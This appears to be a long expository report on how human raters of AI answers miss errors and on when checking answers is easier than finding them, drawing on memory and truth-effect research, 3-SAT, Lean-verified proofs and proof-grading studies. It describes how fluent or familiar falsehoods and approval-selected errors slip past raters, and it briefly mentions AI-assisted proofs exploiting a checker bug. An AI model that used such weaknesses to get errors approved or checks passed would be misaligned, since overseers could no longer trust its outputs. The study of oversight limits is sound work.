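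Ozubko and colleagues tested for recognition failure immediately after each recall, when people had no time to forget. Students studied 24 words, then had to produce a word on every trial and say whether they had studied it. They rejected 22 per cent of the studied words they produced when given strong cues, but only 7 per cent without cues. In later experiments, brain recordings showed signs of recollection when people produced words that they went on to recognise, but not when they produced words that they rejected. The researchers suggest that the cues may have brought the rejected words to mind by association. Cued recall scores can therefore include some words that people did not really remember. But this is unlikely to explain Tulving and Thomson's 63 per cent, because a weak cue like "whisky" rarely brings "water" to mind unless someone has learned the two together.

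### One word, several meanings

Supporters of the two-stage account replied that people remember the sense of a word, not just its spelling. Anderson and Bower cite an experiment in which people studied phrases such as "strawberry jam". They were much more likely to recognise "jam" later in a phrase that gave it the same meaning than in "traffic jam". Similarly, "whisky" brings to mind drinking water, and "lake" brings to mind water for swimming. A person who looks up the wrong sense of "water" during the recognition test will find no record of having studied it.

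This revision allows recall to beat recognition, because the probability of accepting a word now depends on the sense in which the person takes it. It also predicts that recognition failure should disappear for words with only one sense. In a partial repetition of the 1973 experiment, Anderson and two colleagues found that changing the cue hurt performance a lot with common words such as "black" but very little with rare ones such as "rhinoceros". In response, Tulving and Olga Watkins tested words with a single dictionary meaning, such as "cactus" and "handshake", and found the usual amount of recognition failure.

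Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, objected that words like "handshake" and "cactus" do not have a single meaning, because there is more than one kind of handshake and more than one species of cactus. He used surnames instead. Twenty-four students saw 48 famous names, half of them common, like Cooper, and half unique, like Kierkegaard, mixed with 48 names of people who were not famous. They circled the names they recognised as famous, then tried to recall all 48 famous names from first names and short descriptions. They had failed to recognise about 35 per cent of the common names that they recalled, but only 1.4 per cent of the unique ones. The 1.4 per cent came from two cases, one student who missed Atatürk and another who missed Curie.

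The students recognised almost the same share of both kinds of name overall, 46 per cent of the common ones and 47 per cent of the unique ones. This matters because Tulving and Wiseman had found a regular relationship across 40 conditions from 12 experiments. If r is the share of all items that people recognise, the share of recallable items that they recognise is roughly

r + 0.5(r − r²)

For Muter's common names this gives 58 per cent, fairly close to the 65 per cent he found. For the unique names it gives 60 per cent, but he found nearly 99. The students were also less likely to circle obscure names when these were unique (5 per cent) than when they were common (15 per cent), so freer circling does not explain why they recognised more of the unique names.

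Muter's result is strong evidence that much of the recognition failure occurs because a word has several meanings or a surname, such as Cooper, belongs to several people. It does not rule out Tulving's principle, because a defender could say that the description of Kierkegaard contained no useful cue that his name lacked. Muter found this reply unsatisfying because it does not explain why unique and common names should differ in this way.

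Changes in meaning do not fully explain recognition failure either. Hannon and Craik repeated the 1973 procedure with cues that were either similar or opposite in meaning to the studied word. When the original cue was an opposite, people recognised 53 per cent of the words they had written down if the new cue was also an opposite, but only 32 per cent if it was similar. This fits the idea that recognition suffers when the sense changes. But when the original cue was similar, people recognised 46 per cent whether the new cue was similar or opposite.

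Both sides accept that someone can reject a right answer that she would have given with a better cue, but they disagree about how the cue works.

### From old words to new answers

In these experiments, the correct answers depend only on which words the researchers put on the list. "Shirt" wasn't on it, so a person who says it was is wrong. A person rating a chatbot's answer has to judge whether it is true or useful, and having seen it before doesn't make it either. A correct answer may never have been written before, and she may have heard a false one many times.

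The two-stage account applies most directly to facts that a rater has learned but cannot recall, like the capital of France in Davidson and colleagues' example. A rater who never learned a fact has nothing to recognise, and can do better than chance only by ruling out some of the alternatives. Memory can therefore give raters an advantage only on things they once knew in some form. They need more than memory to judge whether a proof of a new theorem is correct.

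The experiments with lures still give a reason not to test raters only on random errors. The wrong answers that remain after a model is trained on approval are more like the lure "shirt" than like a randomly chosen word, so a rater who easily rejects random errors may accept many of them. The figures for words and photographs cannot predict how many, because a rater can check an answer in ways that someone trying to remember a list cannot. To find out, researchers would have to test raters on the kinds of mistake the trained model makes.

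Cues may matter too. A doctor might know a fact that contradicts a chatbot's advice but not think of it because the advice presents the problem differently. She might have remembered it if she had been asked the question before seeing the answer. This is a guess from research on words and names, and a rater normally sees the question with the answer, which gives her a cue that people in Tulving's recognition tests lacked. Recognition failure also makes people reject right answers, which is the less harmful error if Leike is correct that rejecting good answers matters much less than accepting bad ones.

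Familiarity is weaker evidence for a rater judging whether a claim is true than for a person in a memory experiment judging whether a word was on a list. If the test words that weren't on the list are unrelated to those that were, a word that feels familiar was probably on it. A rater may be right that she has met a claim before, but people can repeat a false claim as often as a true one. Experiments on belief can test whether raters still treat familiarity as a sign of truth.

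Recollection is harder to apply to rating answers. In a memory test, someone can reject a lure by recalling the original item it resembles. A rater who can remember the correct answer and notice that the one in front of her does not match could have given the answer herself. If she could not have, she needs another way to catch the error, such as running a program or checking each step of a proof. Memory experiments do not measure how well people do either of these.

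## Why do people accept familiar or fluent statements that are false?

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, even when it is false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, people first read a list of statements that few of them can check from memory, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". Minutes or days later, they rate the truth of statements from that list mixed with new ones. Researchers usually choose the repeated statements at random, so they can attribute higher ratings for those statements to the earlier reading.

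The leading explanation is processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in a statement. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and people mistake that ease for a sign that the sentence is true. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, describe another possibility, called referential theory. In this theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, so that they seem to fit together better. Both processes could be at work.

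### How much repetition matters

Ye and his co-authors combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants, published between 1977 and 2025. On average, people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). This figure is corrected for small studies with weak or negative results that seemed to be missing from the literature. Most of the studies were not preregistered, but the effect was not significantly different in the more rigorous ones.

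*Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026) collects the raw data from 59 studies. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), repeating a statement raised its average rating by about 0.08. Where people could answer only "true" or "false", repetition multiplied the odds of "true" by 1.87, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of that answer to 65 per cent. The effect hardly varied between statements but varied a great deal between people, with a standard deviation of 0.10 around the average of 0.08. If those differences follow a normal curve, about one person in five does not rate repeated statements as truer.

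Ye and colleagues also compared studies run under different conditions. The table shows some of their averages, in standard deviations.

| Condition | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| People only read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 |
| People first did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| People first judged whether the statements were true | 0.10 |
| No sign of whether a statement was true | 0.43 |
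| A sign that it was true | 0.70 |
| A sign that it was false | −0.18 |
| A general warning before the first reading that some statements were false | 0.34 |
| No such warning | 0.44 |

The studies in each row also differ in other ways. After the researchers controlled for these differences, judging truth at first exposure and signs of falsehood still reduced the effect, but general warnings made no significant difference. The kind of sign seems to matter. Telling people after the first reading which statements were false strongly reversed the effect, while labels such as "disputed by fact-checkers" did almost nothing, though both results rest on a handful of measurements. Neither paying people for accuracy nor high cognitive ability removes the effect. Paraphrasing a statement produced at least as large an effect as repeating it exactly.

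Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested whether judging a statement's truth on first reading changes the effect of repetition. In one experiment, 527 people read 60 statements about invented products, some labelled as advertising and some as the results of scientific studies. When they later rated the truth of these statements and 60 new ones, they rated the repeated statements as truer, including those labelled as advertising. In a second experiment, 519 other people also rated the truth of each statement during the first reading, and the effect disappeared. The researchers suspect that people store their first verdict with the statement and sometimes remember it. In an earlier study, the effect had returned after a week.

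Rating an answer involves judging whether it is true, so a rater who sees the same false claim twice in one afternoon may be fairly safe from finding it more believable the second time. But she will have met many claims outside work, in conversation or in the news, without judging whether they were true. Experiments that repeat a claim within one session cannot show how much those earlier encounters affect her ratings.

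### Two models of knowledge and fluency

For decades, researchers assumed that repetition sways only people who do not know the answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that it also raised ratings of statements that people later showed they knew to be false. To explain this, they compared two models. Both use three probabilities:

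- K is the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge.
- F is the probability that she relies on fluency and says "true". (F stood for the false-alarm rate in earlier formulas, but here it stands for fluency.)
- G is the probability that she says "true" when she has to guess.

In the knowledge-first model, she searches her memory and, if she finds the answer, judges correctly. Only if the search fails can fluency affect her. If she doesn't rely on fluency either, she guesses. This gives

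P("true" | true statement) = K + (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G

P("true" | false statement) = (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G

In the fluency-first model, fluency comes before the search. With probability F she says "true" without consulting what she knows, and she uses her knowledge only in the remaining cases:

P("true" | true statement) = F + (1 − F)K + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

P("true" | false statement) = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

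Suppose a person knows the answer 60 per cent of the time (K = 0.6) and guesses evenly (G = 0.5), and that repetition raises F from 0.2 to 0.5.

| Model | F | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | 0.2 | 84% | 24% | 60 points |
| Knowledge first | 0.5 | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Fluency first | 0.2 | 84% | 36% | 48 points |
| Fluency first | 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

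The two models make the same predictions about true statements, because knowledge and fluency lead to the same answer. They differ only in how many false statements they predict people will accept.

In the knowledge-first model, the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate equals K. Fluency makes a rater more lenient but no worse at telling true from false, and a rater who knew every answer would never accept a false one. Developers could therefore protect themselves by hiring people who know the subject. In the fluency-first model, the gap is (1 − F)K, so it shrinks as answers become more fluent. If F were 0.5, even a rater with perfect knowledge would accept half the false answers. If half the answers are false, repetition raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 22 to 25 per cent in the first model, and from 30 to 40 per cent in the second.

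Fazio and her co-authors found that the fluency-first model fitted their data and the knowledge-first model did not. They concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they know enough to judge a statement correctly.

### Conflicting tests

The original comparison assumed that people are as good at recognising a true statement as at rejecting a false one. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) reanalysed the 2015 data without this assumption, and the knowledge-first model then fitted well. Its estimate of K was 0.68 for true statements that people were likely to know, but only 0.26 for false ones.

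Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, explain why K might differ in this way using Tulving's principle that a cue works best when it matches what a person has stored. "Lyon is the capital of France" matches the stored fact less well than "Paris is the capital of France", and a person who does retrieve the fact still has to notice the conflict. They also point out that in 2015 a false statement counted as known if 60 per cent of an earlier group had answered the matching question correctly, so many participants may not have known the answer. When they refitted both models to seven published data sets, neither was clearly better.

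Both teams then ran new experiments. Schmidt and Heck used 96 trivia statements. They classed half as well known because people in an earlier study had judged them correctly 89 per cent of the time on average. They also told participants what share of the statements was true, which should change how people guess but not what they know. The first experiment, with 170 people, did not show which model was better. In the second, with 208, the fluency-first model fitted the pooled answers best, but a knowledge-first model with separate values of K did better when the analysis allowed for differences between people. In the third, with 240 people and larger payments for correct answers, the fluency-first model did best on every measure.

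Shechter and Klauer reasoned that the fluency-first and knowledge-first models differ most when people are certain that a statement is false, so they added absurd falsehoods to the usual mixture of true statements and plausible falsehoods. They tested 198 people. Repetition increased "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for absurd ones. Only the knowledge-first model could account for this pattern.

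In their second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For example, before reading that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, they might learn that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. The knowledge-first model again did much better than its rival, but neither fit well by the usual statistical test. Repetition mattered more for true statements than for false ones, which neither model predicts. Helpful hints did not reduce the effect of repetition.

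The disagreement may come partly from which statements were tested. People rarely believe an absurd claim, however often they hear it, but they hold much of their knowledge less firmly. In all six groups that Schmidt and Heck tested, repetition increased acceptance of well-known falsehoods, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Both models can explain this. In a knowledge-first model, people failed to retrieve what they knew, and in a fluency-first model, they did not try. The result is the same for anyone who has to rely on their ratings, but the difference matters more for choosing a remedy, because better-informed raters would solve the problem only if people consult their knowledge first.

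People may also differ in which process they follow. Schmidt and Heck cite a study in which older adults resisted repetition when they knew a statement was false, as the knowledge-first model predicts. F also may not measure fluency. In Schmidt and Heck's second and third experiments, F for repeated statements was several times higher among people who expected most statements to be true, and it isn't obvious why expecting statements to be true would make them easier to read.

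### Ease without repetition

A chatbot's answer can be easy to read even when it is unfamiliar, since it may have short words, a clear layout and no hesitant phrasing. If ease of reading itself makes people believe a statement, such an answer should seem truer than a clumsy one with the same content.

The evidence that people believe statements more when they are easier to read is weaker than the evidence for repetition. Researchers have tried to make statements easier to read in other ways, such as printing them in stronger contrast, and Schmidt and Heck describe the results as mixed. Repetition also makes people recognise a sentence and may strengthen links between ideas, so its effect on belief does not show what effect polished wording would have.

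The ease of reading a statement may also matter mainly in comparison with other statements. Lesche and Stump cite work in which fluency reliably affected judgements only when people saw easy and difficult statements together. The meta-analysis cannot settle this, because only five of its 366 measurements came from experiments in which one group saw only repeated statements and another saw only new ones. If comparison matters, asking a rater to choose between a smooth answer and an awkward one could make the difference in ease more noticeable. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was choosing between two answers.

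### Why familiarity is often worth trusting

Relying on familiarity can be reasonable. Bell and colleagues point out that people mostly talk to others they trust and look for reliable sources of news, so they may come across true claims more often than false ones. Suppose someone has come across 60 per cent of the true claims in a field and 30 per cent of the false ones. If half of the claims she has to judge are true, a familiar one has a two-thirds chance of being true, so she would do better by trusting familiarity than by guessing.

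Her advantage depends on the false claims being less familiar to her than the true ones. If someone chose false claims that sounded familiar, so that she had come across 60 per cent of those too, she could not use familiarity to tell true claims from false ones. Advertisers exploit people's reliance on familiarity by repeating their messages.

People can learn to treat fluency as a sign that a statement is false. When researchers taught people to make this association, the illusory truth effect reversed. In a 2009 experiment, Christian Unkelbach and Christoph Stahl told participants that everything they had read in the first part was false, and this also changed how participants interpreted fluency. Outside the laboratory, an advertising message repeated too often can start to look like an attempt at persuasion and lose credibility.

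But people need a clear signal to make this change. Bell and colleagues varied the share of advertising in their first list between 20 and 60 per cent, with no detectable effect on how people judged the repeated statements. Earlier work by the same group suggests that people notice such proportions, because they use them when guessing where a statement came from. But they don't seem to use them when judging whether it is true. Raters of AI outputs often get no signal, because nobody tells them which of the answers they approved turned out to be false.

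### Errors that people know enough to catch

Most people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two". They know that the ark in the Bible was Noah's, but they do not notice the wrong name. This is the Moses illusion, which Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described in 1981. A psychologist writing in The Conversation reports that 80 per cent of the people in the original study missed the error, although the researchers had warned them that some questions would contain errors. The same people later answered correctly when asked who took the animals on the ark.

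People miss the error less often in other questions of this kind. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) describes a 2021 study with 40 questions in which people missed the error 54 per cent of the time. The rate was still 52 per cent when the researchers left out cases in which people did not know the correct name or fact, so ignorance explains very few of these mistakes.

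That calculation may leave out some genuine cases. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) found that people who had answered distorted questions were more likely to give the same wrong information on a later test. Some people who knew about Noah at the start may therefore fail a knowledge check at the end, and researchers would wrongly count them as never having known.

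People usually miss the wrong word only if it resembles the right one. Few are fooled if the question mentions Nixon instead of Moses. Moses, like Noah, is a male leader from the Bible, which makes him much like the lures in memory experiments. One explanation is that people first check whether a sentence roughly matches what they remember, and look more closely only if it does not.

People who miss an error in a question do read the wrong word. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) discuss an experiment that measured how long people spent on each word of a question. If anything, people spent longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it.

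Beucler and colleagues tested whether catching the error takes careful thought. They asked 100 people to answer each question under time pressure while doing a second task, and then let them reconsider for as long as they liked. People sometimes spotted the error immediately. Even in their rushed first answers, those who missed it were less confident than they were about questions without an error. A rater who marks an answer "correct" may therefore have some doubt that a confidence rating would reveal.

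Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, showed people questions in either a clear or a difficult-to-read font. People who read the difficult font were more likely to notice that a question was misleading, but they also answered fewer ordinary questions correctly. They trusted their first thought less in both cases, so the difficult font may have made them more cautious rather than better at spotting errors.

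Answering a trivia question that contains an error is different from rating an answer, because the error is in a background detail and people are focused on finding the answer. The Conversation describes experiments that are closer to rating, in which people read short stories containing false facts. In one story, a character mentions in passing that Saturn is the largest planet. Readers who had to decide whether each sentence contained an error caught about 30 per cent of the errors, although their knowledge should have let them catch at least 70 per cent. A developer who tested these readers only on the facts would greatly overestimate how well they could check a text.

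Checking each sentence at least made readers less likely to pick up the false facts. Two simpler measures led people to repeat more of the errors on a later test. In one, researchers slowed down a recording of the stories. In the other, they printed the important information in red and told readers to pay attention to it.

Expertise only partly protects people from accepting false statements. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields, some of which contained errors. One asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were in fact searching for gold. Students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later, but they still missed some, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined. Hiring specialists should therefore reduce the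 number of false statements that raters accept, but they may not use their knowledge on every sentence.

Raters may also remember a false claim they overlooked in one answer, and then find it familiar when another answer repeats it. If a model makes the same mistake often, its raters might gradually come to believe it. Researchers have shown separate parts of this process with stories and trivia, but these experiments did not follow raters over weeks of work.

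### When errors become rare

Bottoms and her co-authors also varied how many of the questions contained errors. People missed many errors in every condition, but they were better at catching them when errors were more common.

People searching pictures for an object also miss it more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects, a task modelled on luggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and his colleagues found that this was mainly because people needed more evidence before they would report a tool, not because they had become worse at telling whether one was there.

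Such a change can be quite reasonable. If errors are rare, an answer that looks slightly suspicious is probably still correct, and a rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should accept it. With w as the share of answers that are wrong, signal detection theory puts the best criterion for this purpose at

c = ln(w / (1 − w)) / d'

A rater with a d' of 3 would then accept 7 per cent of wrong answers if half of all answers are wrong, 22 per cent if one in ten is wrong, and 51 per cent if one in a hundred is wrong. This policy is best only if rejecting a good answer is as bad as accepting a bad one. If accepting a bad answer is much worse, the rater should stay stricter than her experience of mostly correct answers would suggest.

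In their third experiment, Schmidt and Heck told some people that a quarter of the statements were true and others that three quarters were. (The real shares were one third and two thirds.) The first group accepted 19 per cent of the well-known falsehoods that they had not seen before, and the second group accepted 29 per cent. For repeated falsehoods, the figures were 25 and 44 per cent. The group that expected mostly true statements was thus more willing to accept false ones, and repetition affected it more.

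Together, these results suggest that raters may miss a larger share of a model's errors as the model makes fewer of them, although none of the experiments used raters of AI outputs. The total number of missed errors could still fall. If raters behaved like the people in Wolfe's experiment, then in 1,000 answers they would miss 35 of the 500 errors if half the answers were wrong, and 3 of the 10 errors if 1% were. Approved answers would be more reliable overall, but each remaining error would be about four times as likely to be approved, so ratings would do less to discourage the model from making it.

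The change in criterion applies most directly when raters accept or reject single answers. But a rater comparing two answers could also stop looking for mistakes after a long run of correct answers and start choosing by other qualities, such as readability.

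## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

Raters miss errors when they judge an answer by how it reads or by what it brings to mind. For some tasks, such as checking a finished sudoku, they can follow a procedure instead. The result then doesn't depend on how familiar the answer is or whether its author was honest.

### A small case

The problem 3-SAT asks whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Each condition offers three possibilities, and at least one of them must be the case. Here is an example with four variables:

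1. a is true, or b is true, or c is false.
2. a is false, or c is true, or d is true.
3. b is false, or c is false, or d is true.
4. a is false, or b is false, or d is false.

Suppose someone proposes making a and c true and b and d false. Condition 1 holds because a is true, condition 2 because c is true, and conditions 3 and 4 because b is false, so the proposal works. If someone instead proposes making all four variables true, condition 4 fails, so the checker can reject the proposal.

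The obvious way to find a solution is to try every combination of values. Four variables have 16 combinations, and each further variable doubles the number. With 100 variables and 400 conditions, checking a proposal takes at most 1,200 comparisons, but there are about 10^30 combinations. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. In practice, good programs rule out large groups of combinations at once and solve many problems of this size quickly.

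A careful checker never accepts a wrong combination, so unlike a rater who accepts even a small share of wrong answers, she can rely on what she accepts, however rare the right answers are.

This check cannot confirm a report that no combination satisfies the conditions, because there is no single combination to look at. No known form of evidence for such reports is always short.

### P versus NP

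Computer scientists call a problem easy, and put it in the class P, if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. 3-SAT is in NP, and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. The P versus NP question asks whether every problem in NP is also in P. Nobody has proved the answer, but most experts expect it to be no, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check and hard to find.

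If P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. AI has solved many famous problems in 2026, but not whether P equals NP. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, and none brought an answer any closer, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026). In November models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, as Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch reports in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). That result does not settle whether P equals NP.

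For 3-SAT, many researchers had assumed something stronger than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's model found the core of its algorithm without human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For n variables and m conditions, it is

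(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O stands for "at most a constant times". The exponent keeps growing, but more slowly than n, so for large enough formulas it falls below cn however small c is. The algorithm is still much slower than the definition of P allows.

The refutation makes no practical difference. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that the refutation gives nothing new for other NP problems such as travelling salesman, for which the best methods still take roughly 2^n steps.

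With the methods people know, solutions to such problems are therefore harder to find than to check, but no one has proved that this is true of every possible method. Preference-based oversight does not need such a proof. Raters need answers that are easy to check, and a 3-SAT solution would be just as easy to check if someone found a fast way to solve the problem. P versus NP is also about how effort grows with problem size, so even a proof that P ≠ NP would be little help in judging whether a particular person can check a particular answer.

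### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one set of numbers into another. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart, and that another polynomial map can undo it.

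In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that Anthropic's model Claude Fable had helped to find. Terence Tao sets it out on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, xy is −3/2 and 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first output is

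(−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

The other outputs take about as much work. The checker also has to calculate the Jacobian determinant, which is longer but routine, and see that everything cancels except −2.

Finding the map was much harder. Tao notes that the determinant of a map like this could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has up to 1,330 coefficients, and here all except the constant one must be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has at most 120 coefficients, so three of them provide far fewer coefficients to adjust than there are conditions to meet. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force.

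Nobody had to trust Alpöge or the model. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement, confirmed the result with a proof-checking program. But the check is this short only because the conjecture turned out to be false. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, and if it is true there, someone will have to write a proof, because no list of points can show it.

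### A proof too long to read

In November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Someone who read a line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 12 years to finish.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software does the checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors, and that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct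 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A program such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to recognise whether the statement expresses what they mean. Kevin Buzzard shows how this can go wrong in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. A straightforward way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts this version as a meaningful statement.

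That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A misworded statement that happens to be true is more dangerous. If a slip had limited the theorem to values of *a* below zero, it would be trivially true, because no natural number is below zero, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people had little to check. Experts had already vetted the statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Other statements are much longer. Buzzard describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. He thought the best evidence for the statement being right was that the system had managed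 to prove it.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than a reader might assume. Buzzard estimates that of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that the code did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

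A formal proof may also leave the written proof unchecked. When an AI system translates a prose argument into Lean, it can change a step that does not work, and Lean will then confirm the theorem but not the original argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a mismatch of this kind in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Such a mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a student who learns the method from the paper may learn a step that does not work.

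### Errors in the checker

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof, which its publisher had produced with AI assistance, exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the part that finally accepts or rejects every proof. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report.

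The false proof had also passed a slightly outdated version of the main independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. If two checkers each accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, only one in a million would pass both. That calculation doesn't apply to a proof that someone has built to pass both. Similarly, a rater's false-alarm rate on ordinary answers doesn't apply to answers that training has selected for her approval.

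Lean's developers have since made this kind of error less likely. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. De Moura notes that the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have bugs, so the team made a second version in another programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. In Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), the developer who supervised the work recalls that people had begun to worry about AI agents exploiting bugs instead of writing proofs, but he had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

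### Proofs in prose

Mathematicians still write most of their proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, so the reader has to decide whether each gap is harmless. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow remembers spending many hours as a graduate student on a handwritten manuscript, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had nothing to say. He could follow an argument he did not understand well enough to explain, let alone invent. But he also lists famous results whose proofs he gave up on fully understanding, and for those he relies on the authors and other readers.

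Peer review does not always catch a gap in a proof. In 2025 a computer science journal published a paper that claimed to prove P ≠ NP. Allender and Williams replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025) that the paper made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for the problem. OpenAI's October release also had errors in the part without Lean code, where a wrong sign led to the retraction of three papers.

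Studies of people grading AI-written proofs suggest that the result is easier to judge than the reasoning. For *IMProofBench* (2025), which tests models on research-level mathematics, several people independently graded answers to 43 questions. The table shows how often two graders of the same answer agreed.

| Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final result is correct | 93.7% |
| Whether there is a conceptual error | 74.0% |
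| Whether there is a calculation error | 70.4% |
| Whether the logic is incorrect | 66.7% |
| Overall progress, on a scale from 0 to 3 | 56.2% |

If two graders reported faulty logic at random and at the same rate, they would agree at least half the time, so the observed 66.7 per cent is at most a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Graders' scores for overall progress were within one point of each other in 89.6 per cent of cases, so they disagreed more about details than about whether an answer was any good. Some disagreements arose because the second grader marked a proof wrong after failing to recognise a real theorem that the model cited, which was a lack of knowledge rather than of skill in following an argument.

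Graders do not often feel unsure. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges labelled AI-written proofs correct or incorrect and had to justify each verdict in writing. They could mark a verdict as uncertain, which was especially useful for nearly correct proofs with subtle errors, but did so for fewer than 3 per cent of proofs. These proofs may have been easier to judge than research mathematics. The judges were also told how many omissions a correct proof could contain, which would have settled some borderline cases.

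Checking a proof is easier when someone has already pointed to a possible error. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) used an AI judge, which flagged 29 proofs by Anthropic's model Opus as wrong. Experts received each proof with an analysis of the supposed error, and they confirmed that 26 were wrong. The judge had flagged the other three for leaving out a case that a longer human proof included, although the theorem did not require it. This is good evidence that experts can assess a specific objection, but much weaker evidence that they would find the errors unaided or that the remaining proofs were sound. The experts also looked at 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge had classed as taking a different route from the human one. Even if a random sample of 18 contained no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 15 per cent.

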